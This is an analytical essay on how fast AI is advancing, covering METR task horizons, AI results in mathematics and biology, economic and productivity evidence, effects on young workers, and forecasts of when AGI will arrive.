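The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models fail too unpredictably for people to trust them with important work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence at all. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If a system has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and can't recover, it will complete a 10-step task about 90 percent of the time but a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time.

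METR's data support Marcus more than this argument of LeCun's. If failures came only from a constant risk at every step, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, like Claude Opus 4.6, would have an 80 percent horizon of nearly four hours. Its actual 80 percent horizon was 70 minutes. It fails at many fairly short tasks but completes some very long ones, so the kind of task matters a great deal, as well as its length. The risk at each step has also changed over time, because horizons could not have grown from minutes to hours unless systems had become better at avoiding or correcting mistakes. LeCun could still be right that language models lack something essential, but accumulating errors haven't stopped their progress so far.

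Judgement may be a more lasting weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

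AI research includes designing useful tests, and it is hard to train a system to do this by rewarding success because someone has to judge every attempt. Training a system to choose research directions is even harder, because it can take months to find out whether a choice was good.

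## What AI has done in scientific research so far

Biology is slower work than AI research, but Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would otherwise have achieved in 50 to 100. He thinks the results could include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers, according to McCarty's response to the essay, *Levers for Biological Progress*.

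### Amodei's case for compressed progress

Amodei's five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Today's systems do not fully meet that description, so their record cannot confirm or refute his forecast, but it can test his reasoning about which steps of research get faster when intelligence is plentiful.

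Amodei starts from the economists' point about bottlenecks. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from another brilliant researcher, and intelligence cannot directly supply a regulator's permission or data that nobody has collected. But he argues that these limits weaken over time because clever researchers find ways around them, for example by developing a test on cells in a dish to replace a slow animal test.

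He expects a large speed-up because a handful of discoveries, such as CRISPR and cheap gene sequencing, drive much of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had noticed CRISPR in bacteria by the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. However, repeated success is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a first discovery brings money, staff and equipment for the next one.

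Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs work only slightly, and small benefits take many patients and a long time to detect. The first COVID-19 vaccines worked so well that their main trials took only months. This argument is good for infections, which strike quickly, but less convincing for a drug meant to prevent dementia, because even a perfect one would have to be tested for years to show that people stayed well. Amodei accepts that experiments put some limit on the speed of progress, and he is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one.

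If he is right about what holds research back, AI should advance fastest where researchers don't have to grow or build anything, or treat patients. Mathematics fits that description best.

### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

An early claim of success in mathematics was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

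Real solutions soon followed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. But AI companies disclosed little about how many problems they had tried or what the attempts cost, so Epoch AI set up a public test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom chose the 68 problems that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 still unsolved on his site. Each system got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

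GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The two solutions cost $218 and $247, but the whole run, including failed attempts, cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems for over $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Employing a mathematician for a year usually costs more than $44,000, and the mathematician might well solve none of these problems in that time.

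Having to write in Lean probably lowered the scores. The disproof of the distance conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary language, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code because the disproof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

Epoch AI concluded in September that breakthroughs by AI were "real but still fairly uncommon", but they became more common within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and nobody outside the company can say how it would have done on Epoch's budget.

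### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published those solutions on 6 October 2026 in a collection of 722 manuscripts, organised into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed some success on about 9 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63 percent of the 372 families and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent.

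OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the price of each success was about eleven times higher. OpenAI also says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland argues in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

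Mathematicians have checked only part of the collection. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had spoiled the other two, and it revised 14 more. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Sutherland expected most results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help show what kinds of mathematics are still too hard for it.

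Correct results can still be of little use. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found only seven relevant, one of them verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. The colleague said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

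### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. They may also want to check that the Lean code matches the written explanation. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper did not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. But someone who reads the paper to learn why the result is true may be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

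OpenAI's next major result was about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another $1 million prize is for proving that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part. Five physicists it had asked to examine the work accepted the claim on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

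The Yang–Mills result suggests how AI could make up for a shortage of researchers. The proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s but few others pursued. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He considers the proof a very important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. He expects the second part of the problem to take much longer because it has no similar groundwork to build on.

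Checking proofs is also getting faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November the company could do the same work in 30 hours. A start-up called Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Mathematicians may soon be able to check most proofs automatically, leaving them to understand the results and decide which ones matter.

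### The enzyme system

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, because they can settle most questions only by experiment. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for closer study. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken an expert weeks or months.

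In viruses that infect bacteria, a Claude agent found a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the unknown protein as parts of a larger system. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

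Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude was first. He told The New York Times that his group had been studying the same system for four years. For the past three, the group had also regularly used Anthropic's models and given them important findings about the enzyme, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or drew partly on his group's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists could not see such records.

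Outsiders can't determine whether Claude found the system unaided, because the Copenhagen group has not published its findings and Anthropic's training data are private. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, a team at Stanford University also independently described a similar but distinct system, so several groups may have been searching in the same area. If Claude did find the system unaided, the case fits Amodei's argument fairly well, since AI made a discovery that people were also making and finished the search in less than a day.

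The next step is to find out what the system does. Human scientists still carry out all of the laboratory's experiments, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", but Anthropic itself released his comment.

### Medicines in trials

AI can also speed up the design of molecules. Anthropic says Claude designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, but Anthropic reported the results itself, as The Next Web points out in *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A protein that sticks to its target is still far from being a medicine, because it also has to reach the right part of the body, do no serious harm and change the course of a disease.

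*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted how often drugs discovered with AI had passed clinical trials. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded, which is about normal. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense. AI can learn from existing data which molecules are likely to be safe and well absorbed, but nobody has comparable data on which targets in the body a drug should act on to cure a disease.

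One of the most advanced of these drugs is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a phase 2 trial that Xu and co-authors published in Nature Medicine in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

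Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to choosing a drug, then more than three years to get phase 2 results. Even if the design had been instant, it would have saved less than a third of the total time. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a medicine that AI had designed from the start. AI could save more time by choosing better targets, because a company loses years of testing when it abandons a drug after phase 2.

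### Open-ended questions and laboratory skill

A mathematician can give an AI system an exact problem and a computer can check the answer, but most research questions are vaguer. Kirgis and co-authors (2026) tested AI on such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

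Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. But the result fits METR's finding that none of the tests its AI systems designed were useful. In both studies, the systems could do the technical work but could not produce anything that experts in the field considered worthwhile.

Advice from AI also doesn't remove the difficulty of doing laboratory work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and co-authors (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The main series of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the group with language models and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual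 tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and newer models may give better help. The results still suggest that good instructions are not enough for people who have never handled cells. Trained scientists already know how to handle cells, so AI may help them more.

### Evidence across many scientists

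Individual cases can't show whether AI has sped up science as a whole. A paper from late 2024 seemed to provide evidence from a whole laboratory, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by an MIT doctoral student, described an unnamed company that had introduced an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in randomly chosen groups. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Leading economists had praised the work before MIT's announcement.

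The false findings were easy to believe because they were detailed and almost nobody else had measured discoveries directly. Readers couldn't check them because the paper did not identify the company.

The largest reliable studies count papers, which are much easier to count than discoveries. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao and co-authors (2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers, using a language model to identify papers in the natural sciences that used AI methods. They compared the spread of topics in papers with and without AI, and linked AI to more papers per scientist but a narrower range of topics.

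The narrowing was less than 5 percent, and some of it may be because a new method spreads first to the problems it suits. Hao and co-authors also found that papers citing the same piece of AI research cited each other 22 percent less often than papers citing other work did. They interpret this as scientists engaging less with one another. But scientists in different fields who cite the same tool have little reason to cite each other, so AI papers would show this pattern even if scientists within each field engaged with one another as much as before.

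### How AI could slow science

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) that science produces far more papers than it used to, but progress hasn't sped up to match. If the slow step is something other than writing papers, AI that produces them faster won't help. They compare this to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a toll booth.

When people have limited time to read, more papers can even make matters worse, as in the crowded fields that Chu and Evans studied. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them important, and its members can study 500 closely. If they can't tell in advance which papers are important, they will find about 50 of the 100. Now suppose AI raises the total to 3,000 papers, 150 of them important. The members can still study only 500, so they will find about 25 important papers, even though the field has produced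 50% more of them. In mathematics, Lean can reduce this problem by screening out wrong proofs, but it can't identify which correct ones are worth reading. AI that reliably picked out the important papers would help much more, and could easily let people find more of them than before.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors. When scientists train a model to make predictions, they have to test it on data it has not seen. If some of the test data get into the training data, the model looks more accurate than it is. In a 2023 study, they found that this mistake had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. Most of the authors were scientists using machine learning as a tool, and easier tools could lead more people to make the same mistake.

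They also argue that accurate predictions can delay understanding. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept improving their forecasts by adding more circles to the model, which made it easier to keep the wrong theory. AI could similarly help scientists get more out of a poor theory when they should be replacing it. But better predictions can also help expose a bad theory by showing exactly where it fails. AI's effect on understanding will depend on whether scientists keep looking for explanations once they have a model that predicts well.

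AI may also discourage scientists from sharing unfinished work. Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Tao fears that researchers will respond by "no longer sharing any promising research directions with the broader community". In biology, Mestre's suspicion could have a similar effect even if it is mistaken, because scientists who fear that an AI company might learn from their unpublished findings may keep them away from its tools.

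## Whether AI is changing output, productivity and jobs

AI can raise output without making discoveries if people use it to do ordinary work more cheaply. Sceptics and enthusiasts agree that this has begun but disagree about how long a new AI ability takes to change what businesses produce.

### Why adoption can lag behind invention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods (such as language models), the products built on them, and the adoption of those products. Each moves at its own speed, so they expect the economic effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

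Products come later than methods partly because they have to be reliable. In their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a food delivery app that works only 80 percent of the time. Adoption takes longer still, because people have to learn to use a product and organisations may have to change their procedures or wait for new laws. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), people change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while institutions can stay the same for decades. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

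The usual precedent is factory electrification, which took four decades to produce large productivity gains. Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

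Factory owners often had good reason to wait before switching to electricity, because it made no sense to abandon a steam-powered factory that still worked. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* points out that resistance to change was not what held electricity back.

### Why AI might spread faster

AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own and doesn't need new buildings, so much of the delay that David described should not recur. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their guide that instant access has probably sped up adoption slightly, but they stress that access is different from use. In a 2025 talk, Narayanan said that 40 percent of American adults used AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

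Their guide also reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. When GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, use of thinking models rose dramatically without people having to change their habits.

Earlier technologies also suggest that adoption is getting faster. The gains from computing were larger and came sooner than those from steam, according to an IMF article (2025), despite the economist Robert Solow's remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". If that trend continues, AI will take less time than the forty years that electricity took.

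AI may also help with its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, or teach employees to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so better AI won't remove them. For example, self-driving cars have to encounter failures on real roads to learn from them, which takes time and a public willing to tolerate the experiment, as Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

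*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes a similar argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities: even if AI improves itself, its adoption would not necessarily accelerate. This is a good objection to forecasts that assume better AI leads directly to faster growth. It is weaker for AI research, where the developers are also the users and need nobody else's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

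*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that later effects will be gradual. That is correct, but slow early adoption doesn't show that effects will accelerate either.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024. It rests on a result called Hulten's theorem, which says that when some tasks become cheaper, the gain in TFP is roughly

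share of the economy made up of those tasks × average cost saving

Acemoglu took the share of tasks from two studies. One suggested that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by wages. The other suggested that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of those tasks, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments in writing and customer support suggested that AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. Because labour is a little over half of the total cost, the overall saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

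Later evidence has changed some of these inputs more than others. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same method but estimates that 42 percent of jobs are exposed to AI, meaning AI could automate at least half of their activities. Acemoglu's 20 percent is a share of tasks, not jobs, so replacing it with 42 percent gives only a rough idea of the effect.

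The 23 percent figure is probably the most outdated input. It came from a study of computer vision, where a company would often have to pay for a system built for one task. A general-purpose language model can do many tasks without that expense. The table shows how the result changes as each input rises.

| Assumptions | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% | 0.07% |
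| Exposed share raised to 42% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| AI also profitable for every exposed task | 6% | 0.6% |
| Cost saving also doubled | 12% | 1.1% |

Even the last row, which is far more generous than the evidence supports, falls well short of an industrial revolution, partly because the method assumes that people keep doing the same tasks. It counts the money a drug company saves when AI writes its reports, but not the value of a drug that nobody would otherwise have discovered. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while leaving out research, probably its most important part. The criticism is fair if people use 0.66 percent as a forecast of everything AI will do, but the figure was a reasonable estimate of what the tools of 2024 could save on existing work.

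### Adoption, revenue and investment

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half would be using it in a little under five years. By comparison, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his power station. However, the survey counts a firm that uses AI for a few emails the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI.

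AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than the number of firms using AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios reported that it was near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters, also citing a source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, existing customers must be spending far more, because there are too few new ones to explain growth on this scale.

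Spending on data centres is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The 2026 total is a little over 2 percent of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. These companies clearly expect a lot from AI, but their spending doesn't show that they are right. Building a data centre also adds to GDP straight away, even if it never proves useful, so strong growth during a construction boom is poor evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

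### American productivity

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). One quarter is weak evidence, because the figures fluctuate and statisticians revise them. The same release raised the estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

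Longer comparisons are more useful. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain all of this improvement, because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. Growth over the latest year was 2.1 percent, slightly below the average since 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Productivity therefore did not visibly accelerate in a year when AI companies' revenue rose sharply.

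Brynjolfsson is nonetheless well placed to win his bet with Gordon. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent for almost seven years, so he would lose only if it averaged less than about 1 percent for the rest of the decade. A win would show that Gordon was too pessimistic about productivity, but not that AI caused the growth.

### More code, fewer results

Programmers have adopted AI more thoroughly than almost anyone else, so their output should show what happens when a whole occupation uses it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit to be added to its code. It set no limit on what staff could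 spend on AI coding tools.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46 percent increase. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave increases of 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as people gain experience.

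A 1.46-fold increase means each pull request takes 32 percent less of a developer's time. That is surprisingly close to the 27 percent Acemoglu used, given that AI had improved enormously since then and He et al. chose the company as an unusually favourable case. If the whole 2.09-fold increase came from AI, the saving would be 52 percent.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled, so the developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues could not measure how much the extra code was worth. Spending on the main AI tool rose about 20-fold in nine months, to $856 per developer a month, which is still small compared with a programmer's salary.

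Checking the code became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company used AI to relieve a bottleneck that AI had created, which supports the idea that AI can help with its own adoption. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is reassuring, but this measure misses many faults and any long-term damage to the code.

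AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Similarly, David found that electricity brought the largest gains in factories designed for it. But newer code also uses more modern programming languages and tools, so its age may not explain the difference. The whole change took ten months rather than decades, which suggests that a willing company can adapt much faster than factory owners did.

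Across the software industry, the results are less impressive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of new software by only 30 percent, as reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At those rates, each release involves about twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match. People have only so much time to use software, so extra programs may mostly compete for the same users. Download counts also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where easier coding might be most useful.

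Large companies show a similar gap between activity and results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. AI could make the economy more productive without raising profits, because if all the firms in an industry cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. The survey also didn't measure the size of the effect, which could have grown at companies that already had one.

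### Young workers

The clearest sign of harm to workers is among people just starting their careers. In an August 2026 update to their study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. AI could plausibly cause this, because it is good at the routine work that companies give to beginners. Companies can also cut entry-level jobs without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners.

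Others see little effect on jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed in 2026 that unemployment was below 5 percent and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The Tribune reports that layoffs were little changed in September, at 1.6 million.

These findings are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. If they made up 1 percent of it, a 19 percent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.2 percent. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors state in the title of their update that there has been no widespread displacement. The dispute is over what caused the fall in young workers' employment. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A company short of money may stop hiring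 junior programmers first, whether or not AI can do their work.

Economists could tell these explanations apart by comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times. If each firm hires fewer beginners soon after adopting AI, whatever the year, AI is probably the cause. If hiring of beginners falls at all the firms at once, the cause is more likely to be interest rates or the end of the hiring boom.

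### What a transformation would look like

The larger AI's effect on productivity, the sooner it will show up in the statistics. Suppose growth in a typical year is one percentage point above or below its trend. If AI adds half a point a year, as Cowen expects, the change would take about 16 years of data to stand out clearly from these ups and downs, because the error in a 16-year average is a quarter of a point (1/√16), half the size of the effect. A rise of five points would be obvious within a year or two. The present figures therefore show that AI has not yet transformed the American economy, but not whether it has started to make a modest difference.

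A transformation should also affect workers of all ages in jobs exposed to AI, and the prices of products such as software and legal advice should fall relative to other prices. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, workers would probably receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. That share fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But it had been declining for years before language models existed, so the new low is weak evidence about AI.

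AI companies' revenue would probably give an earlier signal than any of these. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, if the reports are right. If that tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach about $1.2 trillion, or close to 4 percent of American GDP. Businesses would be unlikely to keep paying that much for tools that did not help them.

The effects of new science would show up last in the economic data, because new drugs need years of trials, and productivity statistics include little of the benefit of longer lives. AI could therefore be speeding up medical research for a decade or more without any sign of it in the data.

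## Forecasts by experts, forecasters and financial markets

Economic statistics describe the past, so people who want to know when AI will match human abilities or transform the economy have to rely on forecasts. Recent forecasts range from 2028 to 2098, but the dates refer to different events, and some forecasters answered well over a year before others.

### What each date refers to

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives some of the earliest dates, for the arrival of an "automated coder". An AI company has one if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median (the date by which he thinks an automated coder is as likely as not to exist) from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's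 *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). A later update moved their dates only slightly earlier.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. A "weakly general" system has to pass a Turing test, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The "first general AI system" has to pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car, among other requirements. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the second median was about fifty years away in 2020 and had come down to 2031 by the end of 2024. It has since moved slightly later. 80,000 Hours thinks the second definition is too hard in one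 way, because robotics could delay such a system after AI can already do office work, and too easy in another, because a system could qualify without being able to do most remote jobs.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys, including the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast for its arrival was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the latest round it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. Only 10 percent of those invited responded, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies,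 because those companies publish less than they used to.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

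| Source | Answers collected | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
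| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

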